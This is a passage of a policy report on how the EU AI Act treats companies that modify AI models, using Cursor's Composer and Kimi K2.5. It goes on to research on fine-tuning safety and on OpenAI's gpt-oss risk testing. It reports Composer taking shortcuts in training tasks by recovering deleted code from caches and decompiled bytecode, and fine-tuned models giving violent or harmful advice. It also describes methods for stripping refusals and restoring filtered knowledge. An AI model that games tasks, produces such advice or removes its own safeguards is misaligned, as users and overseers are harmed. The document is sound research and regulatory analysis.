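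The Commission chose a relative threshold because it costs more to train a large model than a small one on the same data. With a fixed threshold, a company could become a provider by adapting a large model, while another company that made an equally thorough change to a small model did not. The formula for training compute shows how the relative version avoids this. Let P be the number of parameters, D the number of tokens in the original training and d the number in the modification. The modifier crosses the threshold when

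6 × P × d > (1/3) × 6 × P × D

and since 6 × P appears on both sides, this reduces to

d > D/3

So a company that retrains a whole dense model becomes a provider if it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did, whatever the model's size.

The rule is less even-handed between models trained on different amounts of data. One example model in the guidelines has 600 million parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, and another has 2.5 billion parameters and was trained on 12 trillion. A company could train the first on up to 12 trillion new tokens without becoming its provider, but the second on only 4 trillion. This difference may be partly justified, because a model that has already learned from more text may change less with each new token, but the Commission doesn't make that argument.

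It does explain why a modifier above the threshold should have duties. Authorities and companies that build on the model may need to know how it has changed. Such a large modification also probably used a lot of new data, which matters for copyright and for the training-data summary. If the original model posed systemic risks, its developer could not have foreseen how such extensive retraining would change them.

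Composer 2.5 illustrates the last point, even though it is unclear whether K2.5 was a systemic-risk model. In some training tasks, Cursor removed a feature from a program and had the model rebuild it. The model sometimes recovered the missing information instead of rebuilding the feature itself. In one case it worked out the format of a leftover cache file and read a deleted function's description from it. In another it decompiled Java bytecode into readable code to reconstruct another company's programming interface. Cursor caught this with its monitoring tools, but Moonshot could not have discovered it by testing K2.5.

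In July 2025 the Commission thought that few modifications might meet the threshold yet, and it described the threshold as mainly forward-looking. Cursor launched Composer 2 eight months later.

### Cursor's share

The percentages are enough to apply the one-third test. If a quarter of Composer 2's compute came from the base model and three quarters from Cursor, then Cursor used three times the original compute. The threshold is a third of the original compute, so Cursor used nine times the threshold. For Composer 2.5, the ratio is 85/15, or about 5.7, which is 17 times the threshold.

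Working out whether either model belongs in the upper tier requires an estimate in FLOP. K2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it sends each token through only some of its parameters. It has 1.04 trillion parameters in total but uses 32 billion for any one token, and the smaller number determines the compute. (With the total, the formula would overstate the compute about 33 times.) Digital Applied (2026) reports that Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens:

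6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

Cursor's chart shows equal shares of compute for K2 and the additional training for K2.5, so the whole base model took about 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The other figures come from Cursor's percentages.

| | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's compute | 6.0 × 10^24 (25%) | 6.0 × 10^24 (15%) |
| Cursor's compute | 1.8 × 10^25 (75%) | 3.4 × 10^25 (85%) |
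| Total | 2.4 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^25 |
| Cursor's compute as a multiple of the one-third threshold | 9 | 17 |

These figures are rough. Robinson gave a fraction without explaining how Cursor had calculated it. The Commission counts operations, and a share of chip-hours or spending would differ from a share of operations. Cursor also had a commercial reason to make its contribution look large, since critics had accused it of putting its name on someone else's model.

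Much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts at a task, and only part of it into adjusting the weights afterward. For models below the upper tier, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to updating the weights, and it is debatable whether the attempts qualify. Even so, Composer 2 would fall below the one-third threshold only if less than a ninth of Cursor's compute counted, and Composer 2.5 only if less than a seventeenth did.

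The fallback can be much stricter than the one-third threshold. By this estimate, a third of K2.5's compute is about 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train the model on some 10 trillion tokens. The fallback for a model outside the upper tier is 60 times lower and would be reached after about 170 billion tokens. Cursor doesn't need the fallback, because K2.5's parameter and token counts are public. An open-weight developer that keeps its token count secret makes it harder for companies that build on its model to avoid the fallback.

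### Crossing 10^25 FLOP

The Composer models are above 10^25 FLOP only if the total includes the compute Moonshot used for training. Under the annex to the guidelines, that compute counts even though Cursor did not carry out the training, because when a developer starts from existing weights, the new model's cumulative total includes the compute that produced them.

It makes no difference with the figures in the table, because Cursor's own compute is above the threshold for both models. It would matter if Robinson's quarter referred only to K2's original training, since the base would then be 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP and Cursor's contribution about 8.9 × 10^24. Neither would reach 10^25 alone, but together they would total about 1.2 × 10^25.

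The Commission also counts more types of compute at this stage than for the one-third test. A developer must include the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data it later threw away. A model's attempts during reinforcement learning are arguably data of this kind. If only a quarter of Cursor's compute for Composer 2 counted, the total would still be about 1.05 × 10^25.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a systemic-risk model heavily enough becomes the provider of the new version. The Commission presumes that the new version is also a systemic-risk model, and the company must meet the full duties. K2.5 appears to be below the compute threshold, so this rule would apply only if its capabilities or a Commission decision had made it a systemic-risk model.

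The guidelines don't specifically address a base model below 10^25 FLOP whose modified version exceeds that threshold, but the general rules lead to the same outcome. Cursor would be the provider of a model with cumulative compute above the threshold, so it would have to notify the Commission and meet the systemic-risk duties. Moonshot could remain in the lower tier for K2.5, so a company that modifies a model can have more duties than the company that made it.

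The two tests can also leave a model without a responsible provider. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another company adds 2 × 10^24. The total is above 10^25 FLOP, but the modification is 22% of the original compute, so the second company normally doesn't become a provider. The first company's model is below 10^25, and the Commission treats other parties' changes separately. Neither company has to notify the Commission unless the Commission finds that the change was significant despite the small amount of compute.

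### What Cursor would owe

Cursor's lower-tier duties would be fairly light. Under recital 109 of the AI Act, a company that becomes a provider by modifying a model has duties only for the modification. Cursor would have to document what it changed and which data it added, and its copyright policy and training-data summary would need to cover only the added data. It would also need a representative in the EU. The open-source exemption would not apply, because Cursor does not release Composer's weights.

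Cursor has already published some of this in its technical report, which covers the choice of base model, the stages of training and the results on coding tests. However, *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the additional pretraining and fine-tuning data for Composer 2.5 as undisclosed. Cursor also trains Composer on its customers' use of the product and releases improved versions several times a day, so the total training compute keeps growing after launch. The Commission expects providers to track that total throughout a model's life.

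The Commission applies recital 109's limit to the documents, the copyright policy and the data summary, but not to the systemic-risk duties. A modifier in the upper tier must assess and reduce the systemic risks of the whole model it supplies. Testing only the modification would make little sense. If K2.5 acquired a dangerous capability from Moonshot's data, Composer may still have it, and Cursor would have to look for it without having seen those data.

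Cursor might not get much help from Moonshot either. If K2.5 qualifies as open source, Moonshot doesn't have to write the information document for companies that build on it. Moonshot may also have until August 2027 to comply. It released K2 in July 2025, just before the duties began, and the Commission treats a developer's later work on a model as part of the same model, which could include K2.5.

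Cursor keeps the control over its model that open-weight developers give up, so it could carry out most of the risk mitigation that they cannot. But it lacks knowledge of how the base model was trained.

Cursor could also try to leave the upper tier. When a provider notifies the Commission, it may argue that its model is not among the most advanced despite the compute. It must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. It can't base the argument on its safeguards, because the Commission regards those as managing the risk, not as showing that there is none.

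Published coding results would make this difficult. Composer 2.5 scored 63 in a ranking of coding tools by the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 67 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 65. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, but the Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, and a provider that plans its compute should notify before training ends. Cursor would have a stronger argument if it showed that Composer is weak outside programming.

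### Could Composer fall outside the rule?

Cursor could go further and argue that Composer is too specialised to be a general-purpose model. When Cursor launched Composer 2, Sanger told Bloomberg that the company had trained it only on code and that it would be no use for tax returns or poetry. The Commission accepts that a model can pass the compute test and still be too narrow, and gives the example of one that only transcribes speech.

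But the Commission also counts code as text, and the other models it considers too narrow do things like play chess, forecast weather or sharpen images. Composer follows instructions in ordinary English, searches the web, answers questions, writes plans and analyses data. Sanger's description also left out the general training Moonshot gave K2.5 before Cursor started. Further training on code may have weakened Composer's other skills, but subscribers can still ask it to do other things, such as write a poem. The argument that Composer is too narrow probably fails unless the model does badly at most tasks outside programming.

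Cursor would also have to show that Composer is too narrow to count as a general-purpose model at all. Showing that it is somewhat narrower than K2.5 would not help. The Commission's main test for treating a modifier as a provider is whether the modification changes the model significantly, and making a model much less general is a significant change.

The argument that Cursor has never put the model on the market is weaker. Cursor offers Composer 2.5 only inside its own product, but that makes little difference as long as customers in the EU can use the product. The Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include building it into a chatbot or a mobile app. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* interprets the rules the same way and concludes that a company can have duties for both the product and the model in it. Cursor also lets customers build their own agents on Composer with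 a software kit.

The arrangement with Fireworks raises the question of who modified K2.5. The Commission suggests that control of the weights may be important in deciding who made the change, and a customer who fine-tunes a model through a developer's online service may never hold them. According to Moonshot, Cursor accesses K2.5 through a platform that Fireworks hosts. But Cursor chose the base model, the data and the rewards, and it sells the result under its own name. Neither Cursor nor Moonshot has said anything to suggest that Cursor did this on Moonshot's behalf. Fireworks should not count as the provider just because Cursor rented its machines.

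#### Kimi's licence

Moonshot publishes K2.5 under the permissive MIT licence, but adds that a company must display the model's name prominently if its product has more than 100 million monthly users or brings in more than $20 million a month. Cursor had over a million daily users and about 50,000 business customers when it launched Composer 2, so it probably passed the revenue threshold. Robinson said that Cursor was following the licence, and Moonshot called the partnership authorised, which suggests that Cursor had permission on separate terms. In May, Digital Applied still described attribution as publicly unresolved.

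Moonshot's K2.5 licence probably counts as open-source under the AI Act, but it is a close call. The Commission rejects user caps like Meta's but allows developers to require credit. Moonshot requires credit only from large companies. The licence probably qualifies because even the largest company can use K2.5 without paying or asking permission, as long as it displays the model's name. If Moonshot sells exemptions from that condition, its case is weaker, because the Commission treats charging for use above a certain scale as monetisation.

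The answer affects Moonshot's duties much more than Cursor's. If the licence fails the test, Moonshot must produce two more documents and appoint an EU representative. Cursor would benefit from one of those documents, but its status as a provider would not change.

### What Cursor and the AI Office have said

This analysis does not establish that Cursor broke the law. It applies non-binding guidelines to percentages that Cursor published for other reasons, and Cursor may have notified the Commission without announcing it. Neither Cursor nor the AI Office appears to have said publicly whether Cursor is Composer's provider. Cursor's statements in March were about the licence and the missing credit.

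The AI Office has since addressed the general question in a list of answers for companies. Duties can shift depending on how much a company modifies a model and how much operational control it has over the result, according to CADE's summary of the answers, *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. The office named no company, but both criteria seem to shift duties toward Cursor, which runs the finished model and, by its own count, did most of the training.

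SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August (Cursor, 2026), and *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the product became Grok Build in November. Composer 2.5 is still on sale in Grok Build, so the question about its provider remains. Newer models may not raise that question. In May, Cursor announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, using ten times as much compute. On the estimate above, that would be about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and the companies could not name an outside developer as the maker of the base model.

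## Small fine-tunes that change how a model behaves

Cursor used more compute to modify Kimi K2.5 than Moonshot had used to train it. Most companies that fine-tune a model use far less, so they stay well below the Commission's one-third threshold and do not become providers. But a small amount of training can make a large difference, which is a reason to doubt the threshold. Researchers have found since 2023 that a small fine-tune can weaken a model's refusals or, more rarely, make it behave badly on subjects that weren't in its new training data.

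### Harmless data and weaker refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models that their developers had trained to refuse dangerous requests: OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat. They trained both on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used public datasets of ordinary instructions and answers. They also trained Llama on LLaVA-Instruct, which deals with images, and used a single pass through each dataset.

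The team then gave the models 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that OpenAI and Meta prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives the share of answers that scored 5.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
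| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The team was not trying to break the models in these tests. When it did try, it needed very little data to raise the rate for both models to 80% or more.

Qi and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the accidental damage. A model may forget part of its safety training while learning something else, or training it to be helpful may work against its training to refuse. Mixing safety examples into the Alpaca data helped only partly. At best, it cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, still more than three times the rate before fine-tuning.

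A company can easily miss this kind of damage because it will mostly test the model on the task the company needs it for. Qi and colleagues imagine a firm that turns a model into a chatbot for high school students and trusts the original safety training without checking that it still works.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that after they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer programming tasks with insecure code, the model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and advocated eradicating humanity. The training data contained no such recommendations. Betley's team called the effect emergent misalignment and published the work in *Nature* in January 2026.

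As a control, Betley's team fine-tuned the model on secure code, and it did not become misaligned. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the version trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions, but Betley's team had picked those questions after seeing the answers, because they were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%, which is the fairer estimate.

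Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models. They trained one copy of each open model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another on secure code, and did this twice. They then had the models complete 240 neutral sentences, including one that began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code wrote that it would track the person down with a gun.

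GPT-4o again became misaligned. But of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B did so in both runs, and three more did so in one run. Larger models were more susceptible, and DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B both have more than 200 billion parameters.

Domingues and colleagues found no clear link between a model's size and how much fine-tuning worsened its behaviour. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data, since a model trained on bad financial advice will obviously give more of it. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. Ministral-3-14B averaged 0.565, Llama-3.3-70B 0.306 and Qwen3.8-27B 0.001.

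The two studies may not disagree about model size, because the correlation in the first came mainly from models above 200 billion parameters and the second included none above 70 billion. The two newest models in the second study were the least affected, but this may partly reflect its fine-tuning method, which adjusted only part of each network. Domingues and colleagues suspect that the method had less effect on Qwen3.8-27B because of that model's unusual architecture. They also ran each combination only once.

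### Causes, frequency and cheap remedies

Researchers don't agree on why such narrow training has such broad effects. Some think the model already contains something like a malicious character, which the fine-tune strengthens. Others think the model picks up the intent behind the data, since a programmer who hands over insecure code without a warning is careless or hostile. Still others attribute the effects to the training process itself. Domingues and colleagues note that each explanation rests on different models and data, so nobody can yet test them against one another.

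*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts more doubt on how robust the effect is. It first found that a few good examples could cure a misaligned model almost at once, but this turned out to depend largely on the length of the answers in the training data. After the lengths were evened out, the models could be made misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. The paper concludes that the effect is brittle and may partly come from quirks of the datasets and tests. This is only partly reassuring for a company, because if something as trivial as answer length matters, it's hard to tell from looking at a dataset how it will change a model.

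None of these experiments measured how often ordinary companies run into emergent misalignment. The best clue comes from Domingues and colleagues, who used controls for 12 of their 13 datasets that paired the same prompts with good answers. These controls barely changed the models' behaviour, so a company with clean data will probably not cause emergent misalignment. However, other researchers have produced it with examples that look innocuous one by one, such as statements of aesthetic preference.

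Weakened refusals are a more likely problem for an ordinary company, because harmless data can cause them. The 2023 models are out of date, but Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 study in which harmless fine-tuning still raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51% in dense models. The near-zero controls suggest that careful training on well-chosen answers can avoid even this increase.

Developers can often prevent emergent misalignment with little loss of performance. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and found that most had learned the task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early kept at least 90% of the new skill with no measurable misalignment. OpenAI's customers cannot get these intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so for that model the researchers made the training steps much smaller. This removed 76.5% of the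 misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance.

Stopping training early did not work when the training data were closer to the harm. Schreiber and Goldstein also trained 12 models on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned, and none had a stopping point that avoided misalignment while keeping 90% of the skill. This isn't surprising, because giving patients dangerous advice is itself a way of harming people.

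Developers can also repair a model afterward, and *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) mentions several quick ways to do so. But some remedies only hide the problem. Domingues and colleagues describe treated models that pass the standard tests but still misbehave when something in the conversation triggers it.

The simplest way to detect a change is to give the model the same test questions before and after fine-tuning. A few hundred may be enough to reveal weaker refusals, but the choice of questions matters. Many researchers still use the eight questions from the original experiment. When Domingues and colleagues trained their models on insecure code, the average misalignment rate on those eight questions was zero, but discrimination rose by 0.18 on the researchers' own scale. A company that tested only with the eight questions would have missed that increase.

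### Measuring behaviour by compute

The 5,400 examples that Schreiber and Goldstein used make a reasonable model of a small fine-tune. If each has 500 tokens, that makes 2.7 million tokens. Suppose a company uses them to fine-tune the larger Apertus model, which its developers trained on 15 trillion tokens. The number of parameters is the same in both cases, so the fine-tune's share of the original compute is

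(2.7 × 10^6) / (15 × 10^12) = 1.8 × 10^-7

or about one part in 5.6 million. The threshold is one part in three. To reach it, the company would need 5 trillion tokens, or 10 billion examples of this length.

The fine-tune would not reach the fallback thresholds for unknown original compute either. It takes

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2.7 × 10^6) ≈ 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP

and the lower of the two fallbacks is 3.3 × 10^22, about 30,000 times as much. Many companies train only a small add-on to the weights, which takes somewhat less compute still.

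The Commission could not fix this by choosing a smaller fraction. With a threshold of one thousandth, this fine-tune would still be more than 5,000 times too small. A threshold low enough to include it would also include almost every other fine-tune, most of them harmless.

The European Commission's actual test is whether a change to a model significantly alters its generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and compute is only an indicator of that. Compute reflects fairly well how much new data went into a model, which is what the copyright and documentation duties are about, but it poorly predicts whether the model will still refuse to help with a crime.

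The legal test may leave out alignment. A model that stops refusing requests hasn't learned anything new about chemistry or hacking, and it is no more general than before. The AI Act defines systemic risk, the third criterion, as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. So a model in the lower tier could apparently lose all its refusals without a significant change in its capabilities, generality or systemic risk. One could reply that a model gains a capability in practice when users can get answers it used to withhold, but the guidelines don't address this.

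#### The Commission's reasons

The Commission knew that its compute threshold was a rough measure. In a passage quoted by PYMNTS, it called the status of companies that fine-tune "a difficult question with potentially large economic implications", because so many organisations and individuals fine-tune models. The threshold spares small modifiers a burden and also gives them certainty, because a company can estimate its compute before training. It can't know how the model's behaviour will change until it has trained and tested the model, and by then it may already have missed a duty.

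The guidelines leave some room for judgment, since the European Commission promises to assess cases individually and may change its approach as the technology develops. But its FAQ sounds stricter about the compute threshold. It states that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute.

A small company that reads the FAQ will conclude that it has nothing to check. If the Commission later treats that company as a provider because its model's behaviour changed, the threshold will have given it little certainty. But assessing cases individually serves little purpose if the Commission never does this.

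### Sorting changes by their consequences

Hacker and Holweg (2025), in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose keeping the compute threshold and adding a second test, under which a modification is substantial if it substantially increases a relevant risk, such as discrimination, false statements about people or help with weapons. They reject a rule based on compute alone because even minimal fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment. They also reject requiring full testing of every fine-tune, which many small companies could not manage.

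Hacker and Holweg propose a compromise called "consequence scanning", which they take from a method engineers use to find weak points in a product. A company lists what could go wrong because of its change and considers how severe, how likely and how easy to notice each failure would be. If the scan reveals a major risk, the company would become a provider however little compute it used. They apply this to several kinds of modification.

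| Modification | Usual result | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| New standing instructions to the model | Not substantial | Instructions to produce hate speech or deceive people |
| Letting the model look up documents | Not substantial | Documents from a nuclear oversight agency |
| Small fine-tune | Not substantial | Skewed demographic data for car insurance |
| Fine-tune above the one-third threshold | Substantial | Extensive evidence that the risks have not grown |

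A provider whose fine-tune increases general risk would have the duties in Articles 53 and 54. If the fine-tune increases systemic risk, the provider would also have those in Article 55.

One could object that the changes in the first two rows don't alter the model. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) count only the trained parameters and the architecture as the model, and everything around them as part of the system. On that view, a company that writes a malicious instruction has built a bad system, so the rules for systems should deal with it. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court held a chat app's developers responsible for obscene output because it found that the parts they had added around the model had caused that output.

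Hacker and Holweg were responding to a consultation draft, which contained a rule that the final guidelines lack. Under that rule, a modifier would also have become a provider if its compute brought the combined total above 10^25 FLOP for the first time. This would have closed the gap in which two companies together cross the systemic-risk threshold but neither has to notify the Commission.

### Three fine-tunes under both tests

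Suppose a company fine-tunes an open model on 5,000 good answers to patients' questions and weakens the model's refusals without noticing. The company is far below the compute threshold, so it is not a provider. The Commission could look at the case individually, but it has no reason to, because nobody knows that anything has changed.

The consequence scan would help by making the company think about medical risks, but it would probably miss the risk that the model becomes more willing to help with fraud. Hacker and Holweg generally regard well-curated data as unproblematic, and a team that looks at good medical answers will worry about wrong dosages, not fraud. The company would have to test the model to discover the change, which is the burden the scan was meant to avoid.

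*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. This also takes too little compute to reach the threshold. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission could still decide that its systemic risk has changed significantly and treat the publisher of the modified model as a provider. Under Hacker and Holweg's test, the publisher would be a provider from the start, because the risk of a model advertised as having no refusals is obvious without a long scan. The publisher would then have to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, including those the removed safeguards had limited.

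If the original model was in the lower tier, it hardly matters which test applies. A publisher who released the modified model under a suitable open-source licence would need only a copyright policy and a summary of the data used to remove the safeguards, and neither would make the model safer. A hobbyist would probably not need to provide either.

The compute threshold works best for harmless changes. A shop that trains a model to answer briefly and in the shop's own tone has no new duties, and it can find that out in a minute. A consequence scan would take longer and probably lead to the same answer. If the law treated every fine-tune as substantial until tests proved otherwise, the shop might give up on the idea or ignore the law.

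The shop still can't be quite sure its change is harmless. Shorter answers are the kind of surface feature that affected the results in *An Emergent Mirage*, and neither the threshold nor the scan involves testing how the model behaves after training. The shop would learn more by testing the model on a few hundred requests before and after training.

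## OpenAI's gpt-oss and safety work done before release

A company that fine-tunes a model can test it before and after. The original developer has a harder job because it doesn't know which versions other people will make. Once the weights are public, anyone can weaken the model's refusals or train it to be better at something dangerous. So before releasing the weights, the developer has to judge both how the model behaves and what others could turn it into.

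OpenAI published a judgement of this kind in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, two open-weight language models with roughly 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. In July it had delayed the release for extra safety testing, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe*.

### A deliberately dangerous version

Developers of earlier open models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had reported how often the released model refused unsafe requests. A high refusal rate is weak evidence of safety against a determined attacker, who can train the refusals away. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) therefore retrained the larger gpt-oss model to comply with requests it had refused. This brought refusals close to zero with little loss of general ability. They also trained versions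 to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. OpenAI did not release any of the retrained models.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on dangerous capabilities, also covers AI that improves itself. The team left self-improvement out because gpt-oss was far from a concerning level of that capability, and a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

The framework's level of concern is "High", which a model reaches in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The team used proxy tests, such as finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, and compared the scores with those of other models. One was o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below High. If the most dangerous version of gpt-oss scored lower than o3, it was presumably below High too. For biology, the team also compared it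 with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to see whether gpt-oss would add anything that people couldn't already download.

| Retrained gpt-oss compared with | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| The original gpt-oss | Large gains on several tests | Slight gain, within the margin of error |
| o3 | One point better on one test, worse on the rest | No better on any test |
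| Other open models | Usually the best, mostly by a small margin | Not compared |
| Human experts | Better at long written answers, worse at correcting protocols | Not measured |

A test of the released model can be misleading. On questions that require long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, human experts score about 20%. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored higher than the experts.

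The retraining achieved little in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused the test tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon. Neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss succeeded in the simulated computer networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per task to solve three quarters of the professional-level hacking exercises. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for weaknesses, but doing so against a live system would probably attract attention.

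SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more biology tests. On average, the retrained versions did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a web browser. These results are slightly less reassuring than those of OpenAI's own tests, in which gpt-oss mostly trailed o3. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio's comparison.

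OpenAI reports that its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either area. Wallace and colleagues say their results were one factor in the decision to release gpt-oss. They thought gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already available, but did not significantly advance the frontier.

### The assumed attacker

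Wallace and colleagues imagined a skilled attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could retrain it extensively. This assumption is less cautious than it looks. Most people who might misuse a model have far less money and skill, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a well-equipped team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. The Centre for Future Generations counts hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed.

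An attacker could also do better than OpenAI did. The team admits that its training data were limited, that its tools were fairly simple, and that it did not try to restore the biological knowledge OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Training methods will improve, so later attackers could do more with the same published weights.

Any study of this kind has the same basic limit. Let c(a) be the dangerous capability that an attacker gets out of a model with attack a. A developer wants to know the highest value of c(a) over all possible attacks, but can only measure the highest value over those it tries:

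max c(a) over attacks tried ≤ max c(a) over all possible attacks

The test can show that a model can be made dangerous, but if it doesn't, the developer has ruled out only the attacks it tried. Calling the result "worst-case" therefore slightly overstates it.

### The state of rival models

The comparison with other open models measures marginal risk, meaning how much a release adds to what people can already do. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival models, so they probably underestimated those models' capabilities and overstated how much gpt-oss added. For a single release, this error makes the assessment more cautious.

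Marginal risk is less useful for judging a series of releases. Suppose each new open model scores three points higher on a biology test than the best one before it. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, but after ten releases the score has risen by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and advise developers to also consider absolute risk.

Leading models have become much more capable since OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025. At that time, OpenAI was already treating one of its closed products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a test by the non-profit SaferAI, which found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models in biology and hacking. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks SaferAI gave it in either area.

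The cybersecurity results are also dated. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. A developer repeating OpenAI's study today would have more trouble showing that its model is below OpenAI's High capability threshold, although it could more easily show that the model adds little to what is already available.

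### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A model trained to refuse questions about dangerous viruses still contains what it learned about them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning such information. The researchers, from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They removed text related to biological threats from the training data of some models but not others.

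Their filter has two stages. A program searches each document for words on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". Over 90% of documents contain fewer than two of these words and are kept without further checks. A small language model then reads the others and separates the dangerous biology from the harmless. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and dropped every flagged document, which removed about 8% of the main training data, much of it harmless.

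The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge. The researchers then tried to restore the missing biology knowledge by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps, but the models resisted throughout. The researchers estimate that filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with safeguards added after training. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid one of the added safeguards. A company can accidentally remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning it, but is therefore unlikely to remove the protection from filtering that way.

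But the attack took only 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $100 at a rental price of $3 per chip per hour. The attacker in OpenAI's study could spend ten thousand times as much. *Deep Ignorance* is good evidence that filtering can stop someone with a modest budget, but it doesn't show whether filtering would stop a well-funded team.

Filtering also fails when someone supplies the missing knowledge later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions with another model's help, and the filtered models answered them well when given a scientific abstract containing each answer. A second safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, largely prevented this. But no combination of safeguards worked when the researchers both retrained the model and gave it the text. People can read easily found information without a model's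 help, as the researchers note, but a novice may still benefit from having a model explain it.

#### Why filtering did less for gpt-oss

OpenAI had also filtered gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this cut. They removed the refusals from both models and found that gpt-oss was no worse at biology than its general ability would suggest.

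The two studies may be compatible. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove a whole subject, while a model that sees half of a large biology collection can still learn a lot of biology. Casper and colleagues conclude that the details of the filtering may matter greatly, but developers rarely publish them. Filtering seems to work best for whole fields of science and less well for narrow topics or for behaviour such as toxic language. Nobody knows how well it would work for hacking, because much of the knowledge involved is also useful for defence.

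It is also uncertain whether the results carry over to larger models. By the usual formula, each model in *Deep Ignorance* took

6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (550 × 10^9) ≈ 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP

to train, less than a quarter of the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model. A larger model may learn more from the few dangerous documents that get past the filter. There is some encouraging evidence from elsewhere, as the AI Security Institute notes that Anthropic also reduced harmful capabilities by filtering while keeping useful ones.

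The researchers tried to strengthen the effect by adding false information about biological threats to the training data. This did not help, and it often improved the models' scores on the test. They suspect that the false texts made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

### Safeguards that look more durable than they are

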